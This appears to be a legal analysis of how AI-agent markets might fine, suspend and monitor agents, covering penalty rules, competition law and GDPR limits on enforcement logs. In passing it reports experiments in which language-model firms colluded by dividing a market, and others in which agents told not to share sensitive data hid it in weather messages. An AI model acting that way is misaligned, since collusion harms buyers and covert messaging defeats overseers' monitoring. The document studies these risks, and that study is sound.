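Basing the fine on the largest possible gain also causes a problem when firms differ in size. If a big trader could make $10,000 from a misleading claim and a small firm could make $100, a single fine for everyone has to be large enough to deter the big trader. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid this by making the fine a share of the firm's profit in that round of trading. The share rises with repeated violations, from 35% to 75% to 100%, and the minimum fine is $200.

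Their experiment is decent evidence that penalties reduce collusion more than a bare prohibition does. Each arm had 90 runs of a simulated market with two firms. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without any rules, in 44% when the agents' instructions prohibited it, and in 5.6% under the full system, which imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The experiment does not test the formula, however. The researchers chose their settings by trying candidates and keeping what worked.

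### Why contract law resists the multiplier

The misleading claim earned the seller 100. If it cost buyers and rivals 60, a fine of more than 200 looks like punishment, and common-law courts are wary of letting one private party punish another.

Under the English test, a term is an unenforceable penalty if the burden it places on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. ParkingEye, which ran a car park, charged Mr Beavis £85 for overstaying. It lost nothing when he overstayed, and its income came from such charges. The UK Supreme Court still upheld the charge, because the company and the landowner had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces for other shoppers, and deterring overstayers was a reasonable way to do it. It helped that local authorities charged broadly similar amounts. The law firm Addleshaw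 Goddard, in *A reinterpretation of consumer protection law*, takes the ruling to mean that the interest need not be financial and could probably be social.

This gives a market operator a respectable argument in England. Buyers will leave a market whose listings they cannot trust, and a fine set without allowing for undetected violations will not deter false listings. The operator could submit the deterrence formula as evidence to explain the amount of the fine. An owner who challenged the fine would have to show that it was extravagant. That might not be hard if only one in ten violations is detected, because the fine would then have to exceed ten times the gain.

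US law ties the figure much more closely to loss. The Washington Court of Appeals (1989) quotes the standard rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. The parties can fix damages in advance, but only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. That difficulty helps justify a fixed sum in a market, since the harm from a misleading claim may be spread thinly over hundreds of buyers. It does not help justify the multiplier, because the second 100 in the fine is there to make up for violations nobody caught rather than for the loss from this one.

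A Texas case comes close to explicitly ruling out the multiplier. According to Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in Texas*, the Texas Supreme Court held in *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991) that a clause multiplying the actual damages is a penalty on its face. A manifest that set each fine at the proven loss divided by the detection rate would also multiply the actual damages.

The rule also applies to sophisticated parties. In *Trustees of Columbia Univ. in the City of N.Y. v D'Agostino Supermarkets* (2020), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a supermarket chain had agreed to pay about $262,000 in instalments to get out of a lease, or all the remaining rent if it defaulted. It fell behind with $175,751.73 still unpaid, and Columbia demanded more than $1 million. The court struck the clause down and awarded Columbia the unpaid balance with interest. The chief judge dissented,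 arguing that a well-advised business should be held to terms it had freely negotiated. A small firm whose agent accepted a manifest in under a second deserves more sympathy than the supermarket did.

If a designer sets a penalty too high, the whole penalty may be unenforceable. English courts refuse to enforce such a penalty rather than reduce it, so the party seeking it must prove its ordinary damages, which for a market operator may be close to nothing. Some civil-law countries are more flexible. In France, for example, a judge can reduce a manifestly excessive penalty.

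The deterrence formula therefore sets a minimum for the sanction, and contract law sets a maximum. In a market where most violations go undetected, the minimum may well exceed the maximum. The better remedy is usually to catch more violations. At a detection rate of 90%, a fine of 112 is enough to deter a gain of 100.

Consumers have further protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those requiring disproportionately high compensation for a breach. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The £85 parking charge passed this test too. A fine of several hundred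 pounds would probably fail it if the shopping agent had broken a norm that its owner had never heard of. The directive does not protect the small seller, because the seller is a business.

### Forfeited stakes

An operator may have to sue to collect a fine, but if it holds a stake, it already has the money and the owner has to sue to get it back. The penalty rule can still apply to the stake, because the UK Supreme Court has confirmed that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty.

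The riskiest design takes the whole stake for any violation. An English presumption from 1915, which courts still find useful for simple clauses, treats a sum as a penalty if the same amount is due for breaches of very different seriousness. A design that scales the amount to the seriousness of the violation is easier to defend.

Blockchain networks already use scales of penalties. Many rely on validators, computers whose operators deposit tokens and confirm transactions, and "slash" the deposits of validators that break the protocol. *Comparing Slashing Penalties on Proof-of-Stake Networks* (Alston, 2024) compared the seventy largest such networks and found only limited cases where human judgement helps to determine the penalty. According to *Canonical LST* (2026), a validator on the Tezos network that confirms two conflicting versions of a block loses little if it acted alone and more if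 many others did the same.

Penalties that rise with the number of offenders suit a network whose main threat is a coordinated attack. They would suit AI agents less well, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The penalties would be harshest when many agents made the same honest mistake.

Where the money goes also matters. Tomašev and colleagues propose paying a forfeited stake to the injured party or into an insurance pool. A payment to the victim looks like compensation, at least up to the amount of the loss. A payment into a pool is harder to describe that way, and the slashed tokens on Tezos are harder still, because the network destroys them.

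A designer can try to avoid the penalty rule by promising a reward for compliance instead of taking a deposit. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), six former partners sued for payments that their firm had withheld because they had gone to work for competitors. The Delaware Court of Chancery had refused to enforce the term, even though it found that the term was a condition for payment and not a remedy for breach. A remedy for breach could have been a penalty. The Supreme Court reversed and, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains, distinguished such forfeitures from liquidated damages. Later that year it applied the ruling outside partnerships, to a former employee's stock agreements, as Potter Anderson's *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge* reports.

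A market could likewise hold back part of each month's earnings and release it only to agents that had followed the norms. This is easier to defend legally than confiscating a deposit, because the owner has not yet earned the money. But these Delaware cases concerned people who left and competed, and it is doubtful that they extend to a seller accused of a misleading claim. English courts also look at the substance of a term and will treat a disguised punishment as a penalty.

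### Withholding access and reaching into other people's systems

Sanctions are safest when the market withholds something of its own, because it does not have to interfere with anyone else's property. It can lower an agent's rank in search results, limit how often the agent trades, or suspend it. The market's terms still have to allow this, and the agent's owner may have a right to be given reasons or to appeal.

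The legal position changes if the enforcement software acts on computers outside its own system. Suppose that, after suspending the small firm's agent, it sends commands to the firm's own server to shut the agent down. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers. It also covers sending code or commands that intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and damage includes making a program unavailable. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise comparable acts. A norm requiring agents to disable violators is no defence under either law, since the agents' rules cannot authorise access to a computer whose owner has not agreed.

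Seizing funds from the firm's wallet, rather than from the stake it placed in escrow, could be conversion, the civil wrong of taking control of another person's property. US courts differ on how far conversion covers purely digital assets. If the rivals' agents press the firm's payment provider to break its contract with the firm, their owners may also face a claim for interference with contract. A truthful warning to the provider would be much easier to defend than a threat.

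An owner's consent can give a market more power over an agent. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to stop any agent in their market, and owners could agree to this as a condition of entry. That consent would cover stopping the agent but not, for example, searching the owner's files.

Some penalties are unlawful even if the person penalised has agreed to them. In England, a private car park operator can pursue a driver for an £85 charge, but a 2012 statute forbids it to clamp or tow the car, and the driver's agreement does not make clamping lawful. Legislators could draw the same line for software, allowing a market to charge an agent's owner but not to immobilise the agent.

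### Fixed rules and changing law

Designers have good reasons to make a rulebook hard to change. In Pierucci and colleagues' design, the governance graph stays fixed while the system runs, so operators cannot invent an offence after the fact and owners know exactly what they agreed to.

But the law may change, or a judge may order the market to lift a suspension and return a stake. If the manifest does not include the required action, the Controller will block it. The operator cannot count on this as an excuse, because US courts generally do not excuse a party that made itself unable to obey an order.

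One reply is to version the rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' manifest is fixed only within a run. New rules require a new manifest with a new fingerprint, and anyone can compare it with the old one. This works in an experiment that starts afresh each time. In a market that never closes, someone would have to decide when the new version takes effect, which version governs a case already under way, and whether owners have agreed to it. The researchers leave the rules for safe updates to future work.

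The other reply is an emergency override. Tomašev and colleagues propose measures that range from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity, with a procedure for resuming safely if the interruption was unwarranted. These measures are designed to deal with dangerous agents rather than to carry out court orders. A pause can stop an unlawful suspension from spreading, but it doesn't return anyone's money. AgentCity's human panel, which can amend the constitution, comes closer to what a judge would need.

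A simpler addition would be a move in the graph itself that lets named people restore an agent's standing and release its stake on proof of a binding order, with a permanent record of who did it. Somebody who steals or misuses their credentials could do the same without an order. Requiring several people to approve each use reduces this risk but slows the process. The court could also direct its order to the people who hold this override, which settles the awkward question of whom to order.

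Even if nobody can override the system, a court can still give orders to people within its jurisdiction. It might order a rival that received the small firm's stake to repay the same amount from other funds. If the system destroyed the stake, as Tezos does, there is no recipient the court could order to repay it.

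## When joint enforcement breaks competition law

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to keep prices up or divide a market among themselves. Each member could earn more by quietly undercutting the others, so a cartel lasts only if its members can detect cheating and punish it. Peer enforcement also involves detecting and punishing violations. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *AI and collusion* (2026) that it is unambiguously illegal for competitors to agree to collude and then use algorithms to monitor and enforce the deal. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

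The deterrence formula works just as well for a cartel if the gain from a misleading claim is replaced with the gain from a secret price cut. A regulator therefore can't tell from the mechanism alone whether a system is harmful, and also has to look at what the norm is for and who enforces it.

### An experiment in which enforcement reduced collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a simulated market in which the norm was a ban on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents cannot talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of market history, keep notes, and have instructions to maximise long-run profit. The collusion at issue is market division,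 in which each firm concentrates on one product.

To measure this, the researchers calculated the market's Nash equilibrium as a competitive benchmark and compared two quantities with it. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split it equally and 1 if one firm supplies all of it. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its own output between the two products. The researchers assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far these quantities exceeded the benchmark. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation is more than 2.5 times the benchmark.

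The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each regime.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
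| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition told the agents not to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. It did not reliably improve results. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for the Grok pair but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for the GPT-5 Mini pair, and with 15 runs in each group, some of that may be chance. The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The system refused 244 requests for a suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough, so the reduction came mostly from the fines and 303 warnings. But the governance graph did not eliminate the problem, since none of the 90 governed runs reached tier 0.

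The results are only weak evidence for decentralised enforcement, because the enforcer was a single program that the researchers designed. It had access to every quantity and had no stake in either firm. The agents did not report, judge or vote. If the two firms had policed each other, the only witnesses would have been the firms that gained from dividing the market. The simulation also had no new entrants, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave larger markets and open communication between firms to future work.

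The rule itself is also a problem, because the program infers collusion from the shape of the market, and a firm may specialise simply because it makes one product more cheaply. Agents under review received notices to diversify across products. A public authority might order something similar as a remedy, but competitors who agreed on it among themselves would be setting one another's output.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the same ladder of sanctions to work in other settings with different detectors. It could presumably enforce a cartel too, if somebody replaced the rule about independent choices with one that restricted each firm to its own product.

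### Dressmakers and stationers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, though courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the US Supreme Court applied the Act's policy to an organisation that had nearly every part of the enforcement loop.

The Guild's 176 garment makers objected to rivals copying their dresses, although the designs had no patent or copyright protection. They registered designs and sent "shoppers" to look for copies in stores. Trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy. The Guild audited its members' books and fined those who broke its rules, in one case $1,500. It also put the names of uncooperative retailers on red cards, and members refused to sell to them. About 12,000 retailers joined the scheme, more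 than half only because of the threat of a boycott.

The Court upheld the Commission's order to stop. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and punished violations in its own tribunals. It held that the Commission could refuse to hear the Guild's evidence that its methods were reasonable and protected manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. It also held that competitors could not combine to restrain trade in order to suppress copying, even if every state treated copying as unlawful.

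Read broadly, this would rule out almost any enforcement by a consortium. But the US Supreme Court took a narrower view of group boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock through a cooperative, which in 1978 expelled a member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. An appeals court held that the lack of procedure made the expulsion illegal per se, meaning illegal without any inquiry into its effects.

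The Supreme Court disagreed. A cooperative needs reasonable rules and has to be able to enforce them. An expulsion is illegal per se only if it is of a kind that nearly always harms competition. To prove that, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or unique access to something competitors needed. Otherwise, courts apply the "rule of reason" and examine the actual effect on competition. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price and lost only its yearly rebate, which had been about $10,000. The Guild, by contrast, sold more than 60% of women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 and above, and most shops had to stock some of them.

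The Court said that antitrust law does not require joint ventures to hold hearings, and that procedure would not save an expulsion that was otherwise illegal per se. An appeals panel is therefore no defence for a consortium of agent owners in the US, although the panel's records could help to prove why the consortium acted. Motive matters because the Court left it to be assessed under the rule of reason. Pacific had claimed that the cooperative's stated ground was a pretext and that the members were really retaliating against Pacific's wholesale business, and the Court accepted that such a motive might be more troubling.

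A consortium could argue that its purpose, AI safety, is a better cause than protecting dress designs. US enforcers have not promised to accept that argument. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a top US official said in September 2026 that they needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem.

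### Competitors who control the gate

How a private body uses its power to punish matters much more under EU law. The EU's main competition rules are Article 101, which covers agreements between businesses and decisions by their associations, and Article 102, which covers abuse of a dominant position.

The International Skating Union organises skating competitions and also decided whether anyone else could hold one. It could impose severe penalties on skaters who took part in unauthorised events. In *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules had the object of restricting competition, because nothing guaranteed that they were transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The underlying problem was a conflict of interest, since the Union decided whether its own potential competitors could enter the market.

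On the same day, the Court applied this reasoning to football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, in *Case C-333/21, European Superleague Company* (2023). Their rules required approval for new club competitions and threatened sanctions against clubs and players who joined unapproved ones. The Court held that such rules break both articles if they lack a framework of clear criteria and procedures. But it accepted sanctions in principle as a way of making legitimate rules effective, as the law firm Homburger notes.

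The skating judgment requires the framework to set clear criteria that are accessible before anyone uses the power. Penalties must reflect the nature, duration and severity of the violation, and effective review must be possible. A published ladder of sanctions fits these requirements fairly well, as long as penalties depend on how serious a violation was and not only on how many came before it. The secret, shifting triggers that Tomašev and colleagues favour fit badly if the people who set them also compete in the market. An operator could probably publish the norms and penalties and keep secret only which transactions it will inspect.

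These cases concern bodies that control access to a whole sport. A single company policing its own market is in an easier legal position. Article 102 applies to it only if it is dominant. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in September, a lasting market share of 50% or more is evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company that acts alone. Letting rivals vote on suspensions turns one company's decision into a joint one, even though it may look fairer than leaving suspensions to the operator.

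### What competitors learn from a shared log

Monitoring can break competition law even if nobody imposes a penalty. The CMA treats information as competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence what competitors do. Firms can illegally exchange such information through a third party without contacting each other, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Similarly, one of the Supreme Court's objections to the Fashion Guild was that its members had to disclose intimate details of their businesses.

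Several recent cases involve software used by competing businesses. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott over suspected sharing of sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. In the US, the rental-software company RealPage settled a case alleging that its platform pooled landlords' private data and aligned their rents. The law firm Bristows describes that settlement and also reports that in May the Danish competition authority issued a formal warning about an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. For instance, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen who charged less than the local average raise their prices.

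A log of agents' conduct could easily contain the same kind of material, such as current discounts, stock levels and unaccepted offers. If all 100 sellers' agents can read it, each seller can see its competitors' plans in real time. Sanctions also reveal information about competitors. In the Cournot experiment, each firm's notice included its rival's status, and one notice showed that the rival would be under review until round 11. A real firm might use that to work out when its rival would be cautious.

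The obvious remedy is to let only an independent monitor read the raw log, while traders see the norms and perhaps a short, delayed account of each verdict. The monitor should not also advise anyone on prices. But this makes peer enforcement less appealing, because agents that cannot see one another's conduct cannot check the monitor's work. An outside auditor with full access could do some of that checking.

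In the UK, a firm that breaks competition law can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. The CMA now offers leniency for exchanges through a shared algorithm and pays informants up to £250,000, so a consortium member that discovers a leak has good reason to report it.

### When agents learn to punish on their own

Suppose selling agents have no norm against discounting, but they learn that whenever one of them cuts its price, the others match it at once, so the first agent gains nothing. Eventually they all stop offering discounts. Economists call this tacit collusion, because prices stay high without any agreement.

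The CMA thinks this could happen. It cites simulations in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level, and others in which collusion was less likely when there were more agents and they were more varied. The Cournot experiment found no clear benefit from pairing models from different companies, though it could not test larger numbers of agents. The CMA also describes experiments in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in harmless-looking messages about the weather. Hidden messages are communication, so they look more like an agreement than price matching does.

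Punishment that AI agents learn independently is generally not an agreement. The UK prohibition requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which is a looser form of coordination between businesses, and Section 1 requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Adapting intelligently to what competitors do is none of these. MLex reports that a speaker at a Washington antitrust forum in March 2026 argued that even an algorithm serving one firm creates antitrust risk if it stabilises prices. That argument is hard to reconcile with the wording of Section 1 unless there is other evidence of coordination.

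The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy problems there without proving that firms reached an understanding. In the EU, several firms can be "collectively dominant" if they act together on a market from an economic point of view. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission acknowledges in its September guidelines that enforcement against tacit coordination on this basis has been rare, but says it may be warranted in some situations, such as when firms use algorithms. Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position, so the theory would fit best if the agents drove a discounter out of the market instead of merely matching its prices.

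Most of this is untested. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports several European Commission investigations into algorithmic pricing but no infringement decision yet, and says that regulators hold the business deploying the software responsible. trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026) reports that Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, warned in December 2026 of new dangers to competition and pointed to the US, where price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms is already an issue. A French report concentrates instead on big technology companies' investments, switching between AI services and how agents choose their answers, according to MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026).

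Tacit collusion involves no agreement, but formal peer enforcement can create one, because the agents' owners accept the market's published rules. Before agents can be fined for breaking an unwritten habit, the habit has to be added to those rules. If the habit was retaliating against discounters, adding it turns it into a price-fixing agreement. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to work out how a habit affects prices before adding it.

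### The suspended seller's case

The small firm from the earlier example lost its place because an AI judge found its product claims misleading. The norm is respectable, since accurate listings help buyers compare sellers. In the US, much would depend on how much the firm needs this market. If it can sell the same goods elsewhere at similar cost, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the firm would have to show harm to competition, not just to itself. The loss of one seller in 100 will rarely be enough. The firm's case is much stronger if most buyers' agents shop only in this market.

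The competition case would be even stronger if the small firm had been charging 15% less than the rivals whose agents reported it, and the log showed that the system had ignored similar claims by more expensive sellers. Even if the reports were accurate, the group could still have broken competition law, because a group can enforce a good rule selectively to get rid of a discounter.

In the EU, competition law poses little risk to a single operator that is not dominant and makes its own decisions. A dominant operator that also sells in the market is more like the Skating Union, and a consortium of sellers is closer still. Article 101 applies to a consortium's decisions without proof of dominance, although the Court developed its tests for much more powerful bodies. The small firm would have good arguments against a powerful consortium, because it learned of the suspension only when its orders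 stopped, and because the system froze its whole stake regardless of how serious the violation was. If the firm also had no effective way to get a review, the consortium would have serious difficulty defending itself.

If the market has no operator, competition law has an advantage over contract law because an authority can proceed against the participating businesses. The authority would have to prove that each seller joined an agreement or concerted practice, and it is unclear whether registering an agent under rules that 99 competitors have also accepted is enough. A seller that knew the rules punished discounting would have a weak defence. The authority could order the sellers to stop, but if none of them can change the software, they may have to withdraw their agents to comply.

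## Monitoring and permanent records under privacy law

Competition law limits what rivals' agents may learn about a firm's business, while privacy law protects the people whose names, messages and purchases pass through those agents and limits how long anyone can keep the records. Privacy law therefore complicates peer enforcement, because an AI judge needs evidence and a suspended firm may later need to show what the judge saw.

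How much a monitor has to see depends on the norm it enforces. It may need only listings and some facts about the products to police misleading claims, but it needs transaction records to detect fake orders. To enforce a ban on breaking into other people's computers, it has to see an agent's tool calls, which are the agent's commands to outside software. To find out whether an agent meant to deceive, a monitor might also read its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. A trace can include anything the agent knows, such as a customer's complaint or the lowest price its owner would accept.

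### Paying agents to watch one another

An early design for monitoring among agents needed fairly little information. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical website where agents post content and a norm forbids, for example, defamatory posts. Checking every post centrally would be expensive, and fines might not work because offenders could leave and return under new names. The design therefore pays agents in scrip (tokens that are useful only inside the system) to check one another.

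An agent pays one token to post. The system randomly picks a checker from the other agents that volunteer. The checker earns tokens only if the post breaks the norm, in which case the system discards the post. The reward is 1/b tokens, where b is the fraction of posts that are bad. If one post in five is bad, the checker earns five tokens for finding a bad one, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that runs out gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

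If violations are accidental, agents can end up checking every post, provided there are enough of them and they are patient enough. If violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible. Checkers who caught every violation would deter all of them. They would then earn nothing and stop looking, so cheating would become worthwhile again. The designer can make violations as rare as desired but cannot eliminate them.

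Agents can avoid needing a central bank if each one tracks every other agent's balance. The system announces transactions publicly, agents sign their posts, and everything stops if two agents' records disagree. Collusion is hard because every agent has the same records. But if the agents act for real people, thousands of strangers then have records on each person.

Later designs record more. Tomašev and colleagues want a ledger of transactions and decisions, including the main factors behind each decision, so that overseers can trace a harm back through a chain of agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues needed only public market data to detect violations. This is encouraging, but their simulated market had no customers with personal data, such as names and addresses.

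### When an agent's log is about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and does not protect companies as such. If the small firm in the example is a limited company, its stock levels are usually outside the GDPR. If the firm is instead one person trading under their own name, the record of the suspension is personal data about that person. The GDPR covers the customers' data in both cases. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that agents' logs may contain data on people who had no part in the task.

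Verdicts can be personal data too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats inferences about a person as personal data, citing the EU Court of Justice's *Nowak* ruling about an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper. An AI judge's note that a sole trader misled customers looks similar. If the note alleges fraud, it may also be data about a criminal offence, which private bodies can process only where EU or national law authorises it.

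Replacing names with codes does not usually take data outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted its final guidelines on blockchains in July 2026. Under *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a public key is personal data if someone could link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a directory would make that link.

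A rival that sees the key but not the directory is a harder case. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to trace it to a person. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data to take account of the Court's case law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so designers would be unwise to rely on codes to keep data outside the GDPR.

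### Who answers for the records

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who determines the purposes and means of the processing. An agent is the controller's instrument, however autonomous it is. The AEPD suggests identifying the roles by asking how the same companies would relate to each other without AI agents. If a clerk at a rival firm took notes on the small firm's customers and sent them to the market, the rival would ordinarily be the controller of its notes and the market would be the controller of its own file. The roles are the same when an agent does the clerk's work.

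If each of 100 sellers' agents keeps a file on each of the other 99, there are 9,900 files, and each seller may have to explain its files to the people they describe. A single operator can avoid most of this by forbidding private files and taking reports only through its own system. If the members of a consortium decide together how monitoring works, they are joint controllers. They have to agree on who handles requests, but a person can bring a request to any of them.

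A node is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger. When the ledger has no operator, whether a person or organization running a node is a controller depends on what the node does. The EDPB says those whose nodes only check whether a transaction meets technical criteria might not be controllers, but those whose nodes choose which transactions to include, or who jointly change the protocol, may be. It strongly encourages the latter group to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would then be the controller.

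It also tells organisations to prefer permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, unless they can document good reasons not to. After objections in the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) defended this preference, arguing that permissioned chains make it easier to allocate responsibilities. They also help with transfers of personal data outside the EU, because a controller can require anyone running a new node there to sign standard data protection clauses before joining. If anyone can join, nobody can impose that condition. Complying with the GDPR is therefore much easier for a system with an operator, although the GDPR does not ban systems without one.

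### A legal reason to watch

Every controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is a poor basis for a permanent log, because people must be able to withdraw it without detriment, and the controller then has to delete or anonymise the data. A contract may cover the data the market needs from a sole trader who signed up, but it does not cover data about the trader's customers, who never agreed to the market's norms.

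Most private markets are left with legitimate interests as their legal basis. The controller has to identify a real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. Preventing fraud is a good interest, but the controller will often struggle to show necessity. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, a monitor that suspects a false claim about a battery can ask for the test certificate without reading the customers' messages. Routinely recording every agent's reasoning trace would be hard to justify for enforcing a norm about product listings.

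### Deleting from a log that cannot forget

People can ask a controller to correct errors in their data and, in certain circumstances, to erase it. Entries in an append-only log cannot be corrected or erased in the ordinary sense. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse and says controllers have to build these rights into the design. It also says controllers should not assume that data can stay for as long as the blockchain exists.

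Correction is the easier of the two. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes be enough. If an appeal clears the small firm, a second entry can record that the suspension was wrong. But the accusation stays visible, and a buyer's agent may read only the first entry. Where correction requires erasure, adding a second entry is not enough.

The EDPB says that if nobody planned for erasure, complying with an erasure request may require deleting the whole blockchain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected during the consultation that this overlooks immutability, the technology's defining feature. The final version changed very little, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A company that runs its own log can more simply start a new one every month and destroy the old ones on schedule. Each log is append-only while it lasts, and the company can delete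 it without anyone else's agreement.

In peer enforcement, the log holds only one copy of the record. Agents that read about the suspension may remember it, or may have lowered the firm's reputation score because of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that deletion also has to reach data derived from a record, and that research on making AI forget has mostly dealt with models' internal parameters instead of the memory stores that agents use. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that some personal data still leaked after deletion, and that what users could see of an agent's memory understated what it stored by 20% on average. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AEPD wants agents' memory kept separate for each task and user, with strict time limits. A market could require this of every agent, but it would have trouble checking whether they complied.

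The United States has no general federal privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses and some that trade in data. Its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, so a sole trader probably could not use it to remove what rivals' agents reported. The act's right to correct inaccurate information has no such limit, so it would be more useful.

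### Keeping only a fingerprint

The usual remedy is to keep personal data off the ledger. Suppose the small firm is a sole trader and the market has a case file with the reports, two customers' complaints and the verdict. The market stores the file in an ordinary database and generates a long random secret key. It runs both through a hash function to produce a short string, called a fingerprint, and writes only that string to the ledger. An auditor who later receives the file and the key can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the fingerprint, nobody has altered the file since the fingerprint was recorded.

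The key is essential because, without it, a rival could guess what a short entry says and test the guess. In a market with 100 sellers and four standings, an entry that gives only a seller's number and standing has 400 possible versions, and a computer can fingerprint all of them in well under a second.

When the market has to erase the case, it deletes the file and the key. The fingerprint stays on the ledger, but nobody should be able to connect it to the trader. Before the deletion, the EDPB treats the fingerprint as personal data too. It also warns that the method fails if the key has leaked or somebody breaks the hash function. A "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment is stronger, because once the market deletes the original data and the secret value, the commitment left on the ledger reveals nothing about the data.

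None of this hides the trader's address on the ledger. The EDPB applies retention limits to such identifiers and to the transactions signed with them. The soulbound credentials described earlier have the opposite aim of keeping a suspension attached to a recognisable agent. Even if the case file is hashed, a public entry marking that agent as suspended remains visible.

Somebody also has to run the database, so a system that otherwise has no operator would have one for its most important evidence. That person could destroy a file that would have cleared the trader, and the fingerprint would only prove that some file once existed. A matching fingerprint shows that a file hasn't been changed, even if the reports in it are false.

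### When the observer works for a rival

Trade secret law can also restrict the use of data about companies. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protect information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A seller may lose that protection if it lets 99 competitors' agents read its supplier terms and the competitors owe it no duty of confidence. If they do owe one, a competitor whose agent passes on more than the market allows could face a claim.

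Reporting a violation is only a partial defence. The directive covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, but a competitor might struggle to show that this was its purpose. The US act gives immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers, which does not extend to reports made to a private market's AI judge.

Lawyers and doctors have less freedom to agree to monitoring, because the secrets belong to their clients and patients. In the US, voluntarily showing a privileged message to an outsider generally waives the privilege. In Germany and France, breaching professional secrecy can be a crime. Agents working for lawyers and doctors would need to keep confidential material out of the shared log, or the market would need a monitor bound by the same duty of secrecy.

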